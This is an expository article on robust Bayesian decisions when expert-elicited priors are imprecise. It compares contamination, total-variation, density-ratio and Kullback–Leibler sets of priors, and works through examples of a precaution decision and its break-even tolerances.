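# Robust Bayesian decisions with imprecisely elicited priors

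## Why a decision needs a prior and why experts cannot state it exactly

*An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Most of the work concerns one input, the prior, which is a probability distribution that represents what someone believes before using the data at hand. When data are scarce, the prior often comes from questioning an expert, and experts cannot put their beliefs into numbers exactly. Robust analysis therefore replaces the single stated prior with a set of priors close to it and checks whether the best action stays the same.

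### From a belief to an action

A Bayesian calculation combines the prior with a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed data under each possible state of the world. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The outcome is the posterior, the belief that someone with that prior should hold after seeing the data. With θ for the unknown state and y for the data:

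p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

Ruggeri works through a medical test example in *Bayesian Robustness*. A physician gives a patient a 1% chance of having a disease. The test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The chance of being ill and testing positive is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the chance of being healthy and testing positive is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 0.0095 / 0.1085, or about 8.8%. Although the test is fairly good, the patient is still probably healthy because the prior was so low.

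Choosing an action requires a loss as well as a posterior. The loss is a number for how bad each action is in each state of the world. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The standard rule is to take the action with the smallest expected loss. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, base this rule on the axioms of rational choice that Leonard Savage published in 1954.

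Suppose a precaution carries a loss of 1 unit and fully prevents a harm that carries a loss of 20. An expert puts the probability of the harm at 2%, and we call this elicited prior p0. If the probability of harm is p, declining the precaution has an expected loss of 20 × p. This equals the loss from taking it when p = 1/20, so the decision threshold is 5%. At the expert's 2%, declining has an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than 1, so the plain Bayesian decision is to decline the precaution.

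Abraham Wald's minimax rule of 1950 needs no prior. It picks the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. The worst loss is 20 from declining the precaution and 1 from taking it, so the rule selects the precaution, and would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. Watson and Holmes object that the rule treats every situation with extreme pessimism and ignores any evidence about which states are plausible. The objection seems right for a problem like this one, where a sensible person would mostly want to know how likely the harm is.

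The prior matters less when there is more data. Ruggeri's example is the failure rate of light bulbs. With a gamma prior (a standard family for positive quantities) whose parameters are α and β, the prior mean of the rate is α/β. Once n bulbs have failed after a total burning time T, the posterior mean is (α + n) / (β + T), so the prior counts for as much as α earlier failures in β years. Suppose α = 2 and β = 4, which gives a prior mean of 0.5 failures a year. Two bulbs that burned for a total of ten years move the estimate to 4/14, or 0.29. Two hundred bulbs that burned for a total of a thousand years move it to 0.20, almost the same as the rate in the data alone.

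At the other extreme, there are no data. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that wants to know the probability that its new security system, which nobody has breached yet, will fail. A breach would supply only one observation, and the company would then change the system, so the old prior might no longer apply. Decisions like this one, and the choice about the precaution, rest almost entirely on the elicited prior.

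### Turning a few answers into a distribution

In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe elicitation as a structured process that draws out an expert's knowledge and expresses it as a probability distribution. For a single event, the result is one probability, and the simplest method is to ask the expert for it.

Another way to elicit a probability is to offer bets. In a method that Falconer and colleagues review, the expert chooses between two bets. The first wins A if the harm occurs and loses B if it does not, and the second loses A if the harm occurs and wins B if it does not. An expert who wants the larger expected gain takes the first only if she thinks the probability of harm is at least B/(A + B). With A = 19 and B = 1 that cut-off is 5%, so a single choice shows which side of the decision threshold her belief is on, but not whether it is exactly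 2%. Each choice gives only an inequality, so narrowing her belief to a single value takes a long series of bets, which tires her.

For a quantity that can take many values, the expert's prior is a whole curve, which nobody can state directly. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes the usual solution, following a procedure called SHELF. The expert first gives a plausible range, outside which a value would greatly surprise her. She then gives a median, which the quantity is equally likely to be above or below, and two quartiles, which split each half into equally likely parts. Software then fits a standard distribution to her answers.

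O'Hagan ran such a workshop in 2014 for a project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned. Five experts considered the percentage change, by 2035, in the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over, and eventually agreed on three probabilities. The standard families of distributions have two adjustable parameters, so none could match all three probabilities exactly. The group rejected the first fit because it was symmetric and their judgments were not. They settled on a skewed curve, a shifted lognormal, that gave zero probability to any fall of more than 2%. That was perhaps too strict, but the experts accepted the curve as close enough. Even this careful elicitation, with a trained facilitator, produced a distribution that nobody in the room believed was exactly right.

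Statisticians differ on what to do when an expert's answers are inconsistent. According to Mikkola and colleagues, the dominant approach picks a convenient distribution and fits it by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches. The alternative treats the answers as noisy data about what the expert believes and applies Bayes' theorem to them. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) keeps least squares but quantifies the noise. The expert names example values and rates how plausible each one is. For the families of distributions Pitcan studies, the plausibility ratings are no longer worth using once their relative error exceeds roughly 60%.

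### What the answers leave open

Even noise-free answers would not determine an expert's prior exactly, because a handful of statements cannot identify a distribution uniquely (Oakley and O'Hagan, 2007). Fitting a distribution from a convenient family forces the expert's beliefs into that family and leaves out the other distributions that the same statements allow.

The best-known illustration comes from Berger's 1985 textbook, and Ruggeri reproduces the figures. An expert says that an unknown quantity θ has median 0 and quartiles at −1 and +1, and that her distribution is symmetric with a single peak. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 fits this description. So does a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has far heavier tails. Now a measurement x arrives, equal to θ plus a normal error of variance 1. The best estimate of θ, if loss grows with the square of the error,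 is the posterior mean:

| Observation x | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

Under the normal prior, the estimate is always 2.19/3.19, or about 0.69, times the observation. Under the Cauchy prior, extreme values of θ are quite possible, so the estimate stays close to a large observation. For an observation of 1 or 2, the choice of prior hardly changes the estimate. For an observation of 4.5, the estimate is about 3.1 under the normal prior and 4.1 under the Cauchy, a difference of about one standard deviation of the measurement error.

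The choice between the two priors can also change the decision before any measurement. Suppose that the harm costing 20 happens exactly when θ exceeds 4.5. The normal prior gives that event a probability of about 0.12%, and the Cauchy prior gives it about 7%. Since the decision threshold is 5%, the normal prior favors declining the precaution and the Cauchy prior favors taking it, even though both fit the three numbers the expert reported with perfect accuracy.

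Asking the expert about the tail may not help, because people seem to be bad at answering such questions. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. One group first gave a time they were 95% confident the ride would not exceed, and the other first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. The average first answer was about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people take both phrases to mean "very likely", which is too vague to distinguish a normal tail from a Cauchy one.

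### Where the robust view came from

The founders of modern Bayesian statistics knew that people cannot state their priors exactly. Watson and Holmes quote Bruno de Finetti, who held that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable" and that one should learn what happens when the initial opinion changes within a reasonable neighbourhood. Savage wrote of an "aura of vagueness" around many judgments of probability. Watson and Holmes trace the practice of stating one prior as well as possible, then studying departures from it, to papers that I. J. Good and Herbert Robbins published in 1952.

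Peter Huber wanted statistical methods that a few outliers in the data could not wreck, so he modelled data as a mixture of mostly the assumed distribution and a small share of something else. Robust Bayesians later applied the same mixture to priors, and it became a key part of their mathematics. In 1984 Berger made the difficulty of stating a prior an explicit assumption: "Prior distributions can never be quantified or elicited exactly", least of all in a finite amount of time. In 1986 he concluded that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and sampling model would give approximately the same one. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) took this conclusion as a starting point.

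The field was most active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. Interest declined after simulation methods made much more flexible models practical. Most of the work varied the prior and kept the likelihood fixed because, according to Pericchi, the prior is the weakest link in Bayesian reasoning, or is at least perceived to be. Pericchi adds that imprecision in the sampling model typically matters more, but that statisticians have better tools for dealing with it.

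Some Bayesians disagree that imprecise elicitation calls for a set of priors. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. On this view, an analyst who cannot tell whether the expert's real probability is 1% or 3% would naturally weight the two values and average them. Equal weights give 2%. Because the expected loss of declining, 20 × p, is linear in p, the decision is the same as if the expert had stated exactly 2%. A robust Bayesian can reply that someone must also elicit the weights, and just as inexactly. That reply is fair, but the robust approach has a similar problem, because someone must decide where the set of priors ends.

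### The event, the report and the disagreement

The expert's 2% already expresses her uncertainty about whether the harm will happen. If she believes exactly 2%, and says so, plain Bayes needs nothing more from her. Similarly, a fair coin has a probability of exactly 50% of landing heads, even though nobody knows how it will land. Being very unsure about an event is therefore not by itself a reason to use a set of priors.

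Reporting error is the gap between the number an expert gives and the belief she holds. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, with a probability for each of several ranges. One version of the form ended with the range "less than 60". The other split that range in two, at 50. On average people gave the single range 7.7% and the two halves 10.4% together. It is the same event, and the layout of the form seems to have moved its probability by 2.7 percentage points. The group was small, and O'Hagan does not offer the result as proof. Still, a shift of that size would cover nearly the whole distance from the expert's 2% to the threshold of 5%. (Whether beliefs match how often events actually occur is a further matter, called calibration, and an expert can report a badly calibrated belief with perfect accuracy.)

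Experts can disagree without any reporting error. The five people in the health workshop began with widely different distributions, and each may have described their own belief faithfully. If one expert accurately reports 2% and another 8%, their average is 5%, which is exactly the decision threshold but which neither of them believes. O'Hagan asks whose probability distribution such an average is supposed to be. The SHELF procedure gives a partial answer by having the group discuss the evidence and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. A set of priors from 2% to 8% is another way to handle the disagreement, but its width comes from what the experts believe, so questioning each of them more carefully will not narrow it.

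## Two ways to state how wrong a prior may be

If one expert gives 2% and another gives 8%, their answers define the set of priors, but if a single expert says 2%, the analyst has to decide how far from 2% the set should extend. Robust Bayesians have two standard ways to do this, each of which requires one number, the tolerance. Under epsilon-contamination, a small share of the elicited prior could be completely wrong, while under total variation, the probability of any event could be off by a few percentage points. For a small risk, the two methods give nearly the same upper limit but very different lower limits.

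### Epsilon-contamination

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, define the set as all priors of the form

π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq

Here π0 is the elicited prior, ε is the tolerance, and q is any distribution from a class Q that the analyst allows. If Q contains every distribution, ε = 0 leaves only the elicited prior and ε = 1 allows every prior. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, describe these extremes as complete confidence and complete ignorance.

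One can read ε as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) take this interpretation from the literature on imprecise probability in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. An ε of 0.05 then means there is a one-in-twenty chance that the expert's 2% is worthless, and it leaves open what the right number would be in that case.

The limits for a single event follow directly. If the elicited probability of an event is p0, a prior in the set gives it (1 − ε)p0 plus ε times whatever q gives it. Since q can give it anything from 0 to 1,

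(1 − ε)p0 ≤ p ≤ (1 − ε)p0 + ε

The lower and upper probabilities of the event are the ends of its range of possible probabilities. For the expert's estimate of 2% and a tolerance of 0.05, the lower probability is 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, and the upper probability is 1.9% + 5% = 6.9%.

This range always has width ε, with εp0 of it below the elicited probability and ε(1 − p0) above. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 1997) gives an example about a car that won't start. The battery is old with probability 75%, and a tolerance of 0.2 turns this into a range from 60% to 80%, 15 points down and 5 points up. When the elicited probability is small, almost all of the range lies above it. At a tolerance of 0.05, the 2% can rise to about three and a half times its value, a probability of 0.1% to 51 times, and a probability of one in a million to about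 50,000 times, while none of them can fall by more than a twentieth of its value.

Contamination is a poor way to allow for an expert who exaggerates. Suppose the expert said 2% and the right probability is 0.2%. The set does not include 0.2% until ε reaches 0.9, and by then the upper probability is about 90%.

The asymmetry is easier to understand from another description of the same set. When q can be any distribution, a prior π belongs to the set exactly when it gives every event at least 1 − ε times its elicited probability. Every prior in the set meets this condition because εq cannot be negative. Conversely, if π meets the condition, let q = (π − (1 − ε)π0)/ε. This q gives no event a negative probability, and its total is (1 − (1 − ε))/ε = 1, so q is a distribution and π is in the set. Contamination therefore sets a lower bound on each probability. The only upper bound on the probability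 of harm comes from the lower bound on the probability of no harm, which is 0.95 × 98% = 93.1%.

### Total variation

The total-variation set contains every prior π for which

|π(A) − π0(A)| ≤ δ for every event A

With a tolerance of δ, an event with elicited probability p0 can have any probability from p0 − δ to p0 + δ, cut off at 0 and 1. Moving δ of probability into the event from outside it gives a prior at the upper end, and changes no other event's probability by more than δ. If p0 is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the range is 0 to 0.07.

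The words "for every event" make the condition stricter than it may look. Suppose there are ten possible states, each with an elicited probability of 10%, and another prior gives 12% to five of them and 8% to the rest. Each state's probability differs by only 2 percentage points, but the probability that one of the first group of five occurs rises from 50% to 60%, so this prior belongs to the set only if δ is at least 0.10. In general, δ limits the total probability moved between states.

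When ε = δ, the contamination set lies inside the total-variation set. For any prior in the contamination set and any event A,

π(A) − π0(A) = ε(q(A) − π0(A))

The difference in the brackets lies between −1 and 1, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. Every prior in the contamination set is therefore also in the total-variation set, but the converse is false. At a tolerance of 0.05, a prior that gives the harm zero probability is in the total-variation set but not in the contamination set, where the harm's probability is at least 1.9%.

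For a whole distribution, the gap between the two sets can be large. The normal and Cauchy priors described earlier have the same median and quartiles. The Cauchy prior enters the total variation set around the normal prior once δ reaches about 0.19. But near θ = 1.8 its density is only 58% of the normal density, so it does not enter the corresponding contamination set until ε reaches about 0.42.

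### The largest expected loss

Expected loss is an average, so under a contaminated prior it is 1 − ε times the elicited expected loss plus ε times the expected loss under q. The worst that q can do is put everything on the state with the greatest loss. With L for the loss of an action and E0 for an average under the elicited prior, this gives

largest expected loss = (1 − ε)E0[L] + ε max L

For declining the precaution, this is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.38. At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary Bayesian expected loss, and at ε = 1 it gives the worst possible loss, which Wald's minimax rule minimizes.

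Under total variation, the worst prior moves probability δ from the mildest states to the worst one. Chen and colleagues write the resulting expected loss as (1 − δ) times the conditional value at risk, plus δ max L. Here the conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst 1 − δ share of outcomes. For declining the precaution, a probability of 0.05 moves from a loss of 0 to a loss of 20, so the largest expected loss is 0.4 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.40.

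These two answers are close because nearly all the elicited probability is on the mildest state. They can differ more when it is not. Suppose an old machine costs 10 to keep running in a normal year, nothing in a lucky year and 20 in a bad one, with elicited probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%. The elicited expected cost is 9.9. Contamination at 0.05 takes probability from all three states in proportion, including the bad one, and puts it on the bad year, so the largest expected cost is 0.95 × 9.9 + 0.05 × 20, or about 10.4. Under total variation, the worst case moves the lucky year's whole 3% and another 2% from the normal year to the bad year, so the largest expected cost is 10.7.

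Contamination is also simpler to compute with in large problems. Expected loss is linear in the prior, so its largest and smallest values occur at extreme priors, those that are not mixtures of other priors in the set. The contamination set has at most one extreme prior for each state, the prior that puts all of ε on that state. With ten states, that is at most ten, while the total-variation set can have up to 6,300, according to a formula in *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019). The paper compares several such sets and rates contamination the best overall, though the ranking depends on which property matters.

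Both formulas fail when losses have no upper limit. If loss grows without limit as θ increases, an unrestricted q can place its probability on arbitrarily large values of θ, so the largest expected loss is infinite at any tolerance above zero. Chen and colleagues study this problem for distributions of future data, where the mathematics is the same. They use past data to find a bounded region that holds most of the probability, confine the contamination to that region, and bound the loss outside it separately.

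### Limits on the shape of the contamination

For a continuous quantity, an arbitrary q allows priors that nobody would hold, such as one with an added spike of 5% at exactly θ = 4.7. Watson and Holmes note that analysts usually restrict the class Q so that it doesn't become too big. Berger and Berliner consider two restrictions. One allows only symmetric contaminations with a single peak, and the other allows any contamination that leaves the mixed prior π with a single peak. Sivaganesan, in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, also requires the mixed prior to peak where the elicited prior did.

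How much a restriction helps depends on the event. Take the normal prior for θ, a tolerance of 0.05, and contaminations with a single peak at 0. A density that falls away on both sides of 0 is a stack of flat blocks, each of which starts at 0 and runs some distance to the left or right. So the most probability that q can give an event is the most that any one flat block can give it. For the event that θ lies between 4.5 and 5.5, the best block runs from 0 to 5.5 and puts 1/5.5, or 18%, of its probability there. If q must also be symmetric, the block has to run from −5.5 to 5.5, and the figure is 9%. The resulting upper probabilities are:

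| Event | Elicited prior | Any q | q with one peak, at 0 | q also symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ between 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.11% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| θ above 4.5 | 0.12% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 2.6% |

Requiring q to have a single peak does not lower the maximum probability it can give to θ above 4.5, because a flat block can run from 0 to any distance and put almost all its probability there. Requiring symmetry halves that maximum, since half of the block must lie below 0. This is enough to settle the decision if, as before, the harm, with a loss of 20, happens exactly when θ exceeds 4.5. With an arbitrary q, the probability of harm can rise just over the 5% threshold, but with a symmetric q, every prior in the set favors declining the precaution. The restriction seems fair here, because the expert said her distribution was symmetric with a single peak. It would not have been fair in the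 health workshop, where the experts rejected a symmetric curve.

No such restriction is available for a single yes-or-no event, because q is then a single number, the probability of harm if the expert's answer is worthless, and has no shape to restrict. The analyst can cap q. A cap of 50%, for instance, would lower the upper probability from 6.9% to 4.4%. But choosing a cap requires a new judgment about how likely the harm is, which is what the analyst consulted the expert to get.

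### Sets that limit errors by a factor

An expert may be less sure of the order of magnitude than of anything else. She says 1 in 50, and would not be shocked to hear 1 in 500. Density-ratio sets suit this kind of doubt. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) traces them to a 1981 paper by DeRobertis and Hartigan. In the simplest version, which Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, calls a constant odds ratio model, the analyst picks a factor k and admits every prior for which

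π(A)/π(B) ≥ (1/k) × π0(A)/π0(B) for all events A and B

Swapping A and B shows that no ratio can rise by more than a factor of k either. The odds of a single event can therefore be off by a factor of up to k in either direction. A probability of 2% is odds of 1:49. With k = 10, the odds can range from 1:490 to 10:49, so the probability can range from about 0.2% to about 17%. A probability of one in a million can rise only to about one in 100,000, whereas contamination at 0.05 could raise it to about 5%.

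The Kullback–Leibler ball also works with ratios, but it limits their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π0 is the average, under π, of the logarithm of π/π0, and the ball contains all priors for which this is at most some radius C. Watson and Holmes show that the prior in the ball with the largest expected loss has the form

π(θ) ∝ π0(θ) exp(λL(θ))

where λ grows with C. Instead of moving a block of probability to the single worst state, this "tilts" the whole prior toward states with greater losses. When there are only two states, with losses of 0 and 20, it multiplies the odds of harm by exp(20λ), so the worst case is an error by a factor, as in a density-ratio set. But a limit on the average does not hold every probability near its elicited value. A radius of 0.039 is just large enough to take the 2% up to 7%. Taking it down to zero requires a radius of only 0.020, so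 the same ball includes the belief that the harm is impossible.

A third set comes from horse racing. A bookmaker who thinks a bet is worth p0 sells it for more, to cover costs and make a profit. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) describes the pari-mutuel model, in which the upper probability of an event is (1 + δ)p0, up to a maximum of 1. This set reverses contamination by treating the elicited prior as the contaminated one, a mixture of a sound belief and a small share of something spurious. With a markup δ of 5%, the range for the expert's 2% is 0 to 2.1%, so the set allows for an expert who overstates the probability but hardly at all for one who understates it.

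The lower probabilities of three of these sets have the same form. Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig (2023), in *Vertical Barrier Models as Unified Distortions*, write them as bp0 + a, cut off at 0. Contamination has b = 1 − ε and a = 0, total variation has b = 1 and a = −δ, and the pari-mutuel model has b = 1 + δ and a = −δ. Here are all five sets applied to the 2%:

| Set | What it limits | Size | Range |
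|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, any q | The fraction by which any probability can fall | ε = 0.05 | 1.9% to 6.9% |
| Total variation | The points by which any probability can change | δ = 0.05 | 0 to 7% |
| Pari-mutuel | The fraction by which any probability can rise | δ = 0.05 | 0 to 2.1% |
| Density ratio | The factor by which any odds can change | k = 10 | 0.2% to 17% |
| Kullback–Leibler | The average logarithm of the ratio to the elicited prior | C = 0.039 | 0 to 7% |

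A tolerance of 0.05 means different things in different rows, so an analyst who reports a tolerance has to say which set it belongs to.

### Matching the set to the mistake

Contamination with arbitrary q suits an expert who has probably thought the question through but may have missed something. For example, an engineer at the company with the new security system might estimate the chance of a breach from every route into the system she can think of. If she has missed one, her estimate is too low, and we cannot tell from what she said by how much.

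Total variation suits errors that are about the same number of percentage points whatever the expert's answer, such as those from rounding or a form's layout. The Olympic medals form seems to have moved a probability by 2.7 points. With δ = 0.027, the expert's 2% becomes a range from 0 to 4.7%. Points are also the natural unit for losses, because each extra point of probability adds 0.2 to the expected loss of declining, whether the probability starts at 2% or 50%. The drawback is that for a rare harm, any tolerance large enough to matter gives a range that includes zero, which an expert who says 2% has usually ruled out.

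Density-ratio sets avoid this because they keep every positive probability above zero. But they also leave zero probabilities at zero, as does a Kullback–Leibler ball. This matters when the software that fits a curve has assigned zero probability to an event. The curve from the health workshop gave no probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate of long-term illness. However large the factor or the radius, every prior in these sets gives such a fall zero probability, whereas contamination at 0.05 would let its probability rise to 5%.

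Factor-based sets have similar trouble with heavy tails. The ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density grows without limit far from the center, so no density-ratio set around the normal prior contains the Cauchy prior. No Kullback–Leibler ball does either, because the divergence is infinite. An analyst who worries that an expert's tails are heavier than the fitted curve should probably use contamination or total variation.

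A Kullback–Leibler ball is hard to match to any specific mistake an expert might make. Its appeal is mathematical. Watson and Holmes prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same worst-case distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in batches.

Corsato and colleagues point out that the distributions in a set can simply be the opinions of different experts, in which case the lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any expert gives it. Disagreement between experts can therefore be represented without any of the sets described above.

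### A set of priors and a distribution over priors

A Bayesian who is unsure about a probability can also put a distribution over its possible values, called a second-order distribution. This resembles a set of priors with a weight on each. For a single event and a single choice, the weighted set is equivalent to one prior, its mean, because expected loss is linear in the probability of harm, p. The same was true of the earlier average of 1% and 3%. The decision is the same whether p is certain to be 2%, or is 0 with probability 90% and 20% with probability 10%.

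Watson and Holmes describe a more elaborate version, in which the analyst spreads probability over many alternative models centred on the original one and averages over them. If the average is the original model, every expected loss stays the same, so the analyst makes the same choice.

The Ellsberg paradox shows the difference between the two approaches. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls. Another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for drawing a red ball typically prefer to draw from the first urn. A second-order distribution that treats the two colors alike also gives red an average probability of 50% in the second urn, so it provides no reason to prefer the first. A set of priors can provide a reason, because it gives red a probability of exactly 50% in the first urn and anything from 0 to 100% in the second.

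The spread of a second-order distribution matters once there is more than one event. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the same p governs two harms that are otherwise independent. The chance that both happen is the average of p², which is 0.05%. If p were exactly 2%, that chance would be 0.04%. The spread also affects how quickly evidence changes the estimate.

Contamination reduces to an ordinary Bayesian calculation if the analyst is willing to specify q. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the expert's answer is worthless, and she sets the probability of harm in that case, q, at 50%. Her overall probability of harm is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, and she declines the precaution. Taking it would be the better choice only if q were above 62%. If she cannot say whether q is above or below 62%, she has no single prior that settles the decision, only a range of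 probabilities from 1.9% to 6.9%.

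## How much error in the prior a decision can stand

A tolerance of 0.05 leaves the decision in doubt. At a tolerance of 0.02, contamination allows only probabilities from 1.96% to 3.96%, and every prior in the set favors declining the precaution. The break-even tolerance lies between the two. It is the smallest tolerance at which the originally best action is no longer strictly best under some prior in the set. Analysts who know this number only have to judge whether the expert's error could be that large, rather than estimate how large it might be.

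### The break-even tolerance for two actions

With two actions, the decision changes when the probability of harm reaches the threshold t. If the elicited probability p0 is below t, the decision can change once the highest probability in the set reaches t. The highest probability in the total-variation set is p0 + δ, which equals t when δ = t − p0. In the contamination set it is (1 − ε)p0 + ε, which equals t when ε = (t − p0)/(1 − p0). If p0 is above t, the decision can change once the lowest probability in the set falls to t. The lowest probabilities in the two sets are p0 − δ and (1 − ε)p0, so the break-even tolerances are δ = p0 − t and ε = 1 − t/p0.

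For the expert's 2%, the break-even tolerance is 0.03 under total variation and 0.03/0.98, or 0.031, under contamination. If she had said 10%, the plain Bayesian decision would be to take the precaution, and the break-even tolerance would be 0.05 under total variation but 0.5 under contamination.

The measures agree about the 2% but differ by a factor of ten about the 10%, because contamination can add a lot of probability to a rare event but can remove it only in proportion to the share of the prior it replaces. Lowering 10% to 5% requires replacing half of the elicited prior with a distribution that gives the harm zero probability. Total variation measures only how much probability moves, regardless of direction, so the same change counts as five percentage points.

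Chen and colleagues compare contamination, which adds probability to the worst states, with deletion, which removes probability from the mildest states and rescales the rest. The deletion set is the pari-mutuel set on a different scale. The two make opposite decisions look secure. Lowering the probability of harm from 10% to 5% requires deleting only 5.3% of the prior, all of it from the harm, while raising it from 2% to 5% requires deleting 60%, all of it from the absence of harm. A total-variation set contains both the contamination set and the deletion set of the same size, so its break-even tolerance is never larger than either of theirs.

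Sets defined by ratios give different results again. In *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, Plummer (2026) derives the Kullback–Leibler distance from a stated probability to the point where the decision changes, for a choice with a 50% threshold. For a stated probability p0 and a threshold t, this distance is t ln(t/p0) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p0)).

| Break-even size, threshold 5% | Elicited 2% | Elicited 10% |
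|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Contamination | 0.031 | 0.50 |
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.053 |
| Density ratio (factor on the odds) | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0163 | 0.0167 |

The decisions are about equally secure by the two ratio measures. Reporting only the contamination figure for the 10% would make the precaution look much better supported than it is. If the expert may be exaggerating, the relevant figure is the 0.05.

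### What a wrong prior can cost

A small error in the prior can change which option is best even when choosing the wrong one adds little expected loss. Suppose there is also a partial precaution, which costs 0.3 and reduces the loss from the harm to 8. Its expected loss is 0.3 + 8p, so it beats declining once p exceeds 2.5%, and the full precaution beats it only above 8.75%. The break-even tolerance for declining falls from 0.03 to 0.005. But if p is really 3%, declining has an expected loss of 0.60 and the partial precaution 0.54, so declining by mistake adds an expected loss of only 0.06.

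*Robust Bayes Acts under Prior Perturbations* (Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2026) defines two quantities for problems with several actions. The "robustness radius" of an action is the largest change in the prior under which it stays best, and the "contamination need" of a rival is the smallest change that makes the rival best. Here the contamination need is 0.005 for the partial precaution and 0.069 for the full one. The robustness radius for declining is therefore 0.005, because declining stops being best as soon as any rival overtakes it.

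The cost of a mistake is the regret, the difference between the expected loss of the action taken and that of the best action. For two actions, let D be the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the alternative, in each state of the world. Its average under the elicited prior, E0[D], is negative or zero, since otherwise the analyst would have chosen the alternative. Another prior in the total-variation set can differ by moving at most δ of probability between states. The most damaging move takes probability from the state where D is smallest to the state where D is largest, and each unit moved adds at most the range of D. So for every prior π in the set,

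Eπ[D] ≤ E0[D] + δ(max D − min D)

If the right-hand side is negative, the action taken is still best and there is no regret.

In the original example with two actions, the loss from declining is 1 less than the loss from the precaution if there is no harm and 19 more if there is. D is −1 or 19, with a range of 20, and its elicited average is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. At a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is −0.6 + 0.05 × 20 = 0.4. This matches the earlier result under total variation, where the largest expected loss of declining is 1.4, or 0.4 more than the loss from the precaution. The bound reaches zero at δ = 0.6/20 = 0.03, the break-even tolerance found above.

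With more than two states, the bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose the old machine's yearly cost ranges from 0 to 20, with an elicited average of 9.9, and a replacement would cost 10.5 whatever happens. Then E0[D] is −0.6, and at a tolerance of 0.05 the bound is again 0.4. The true maximum is only 10.7 − 10.5 = 0.2, because the lucky year has a probability of 3%, so the full 5% can't be shifted from it to the worst year.

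The difference D is more useful than a comparison of each action's worst case because the actions' ranges of expected loss can overlap even when one action is better under every prior. Suppose an earthquake, with an elicited probability of 1%, would add a loss of 1,000 whether or not anyone takes the precaution. At a tolerance of 0.02, the expected loss of either action can be anything from 1 to 30, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. But the earthquake cancels out of D, and declining is still better under every prior in the set. Watson and Holmes make the same point about Kullback–Leibler sets, where separate plots of each action's worst expected loss cannot show whether one action is better under every prior in the set.

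Plummer defines robustness so that a change of action counts as a failure only if the regret exceeds a chosen amount. If a regret of 0.2 is acceptable, the expert's 2% can be wrong by 0.04 instead of 0.03.

Errors in the prior can do more damage when decisions come in a sequence. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible state of the world from the current posterior, takes the action that would be best in it, observes the reward and repeats. Over H steps, a prior that differs from the right one by δ in total variation changes the expected total reward by at most 2H²δB, where B is the largest gap between the average rewards of any two actions. One of their examples is a website that recommends articles to a new user. If each click is worth 1 and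 δ is 0.01, the site's expected loss is at most half a click over five recommendations and two clicks over ten. Over fifty recommendations the bound is fifty clicks, which is already the most the site could lose with any prior. For the worst priors, the growth with the square of H is unavoidable.

### Distance from the threshold and size of the stakes

A prior far from the threshold can be inexact without changing the decision. If an expert says 60%, she could be 55 percentage points too high and the decision would still be to take the precaution. There is therefore no reason to question her further about whether she means 60% or 70%.

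Larger stakes leave less room for error. Suppose the harm costs 20,000 and the precaution still costs 1, so the threshold falls to 0.005%. If the expert says 0.002%, declining still has an expected loss of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.6. But the range of D is now 20,000, so the break-even tolerance is 0.00003. At a tolerance of 0.05, the possible regret is −0.6 + 0.05 × 20,000 = 999.4.

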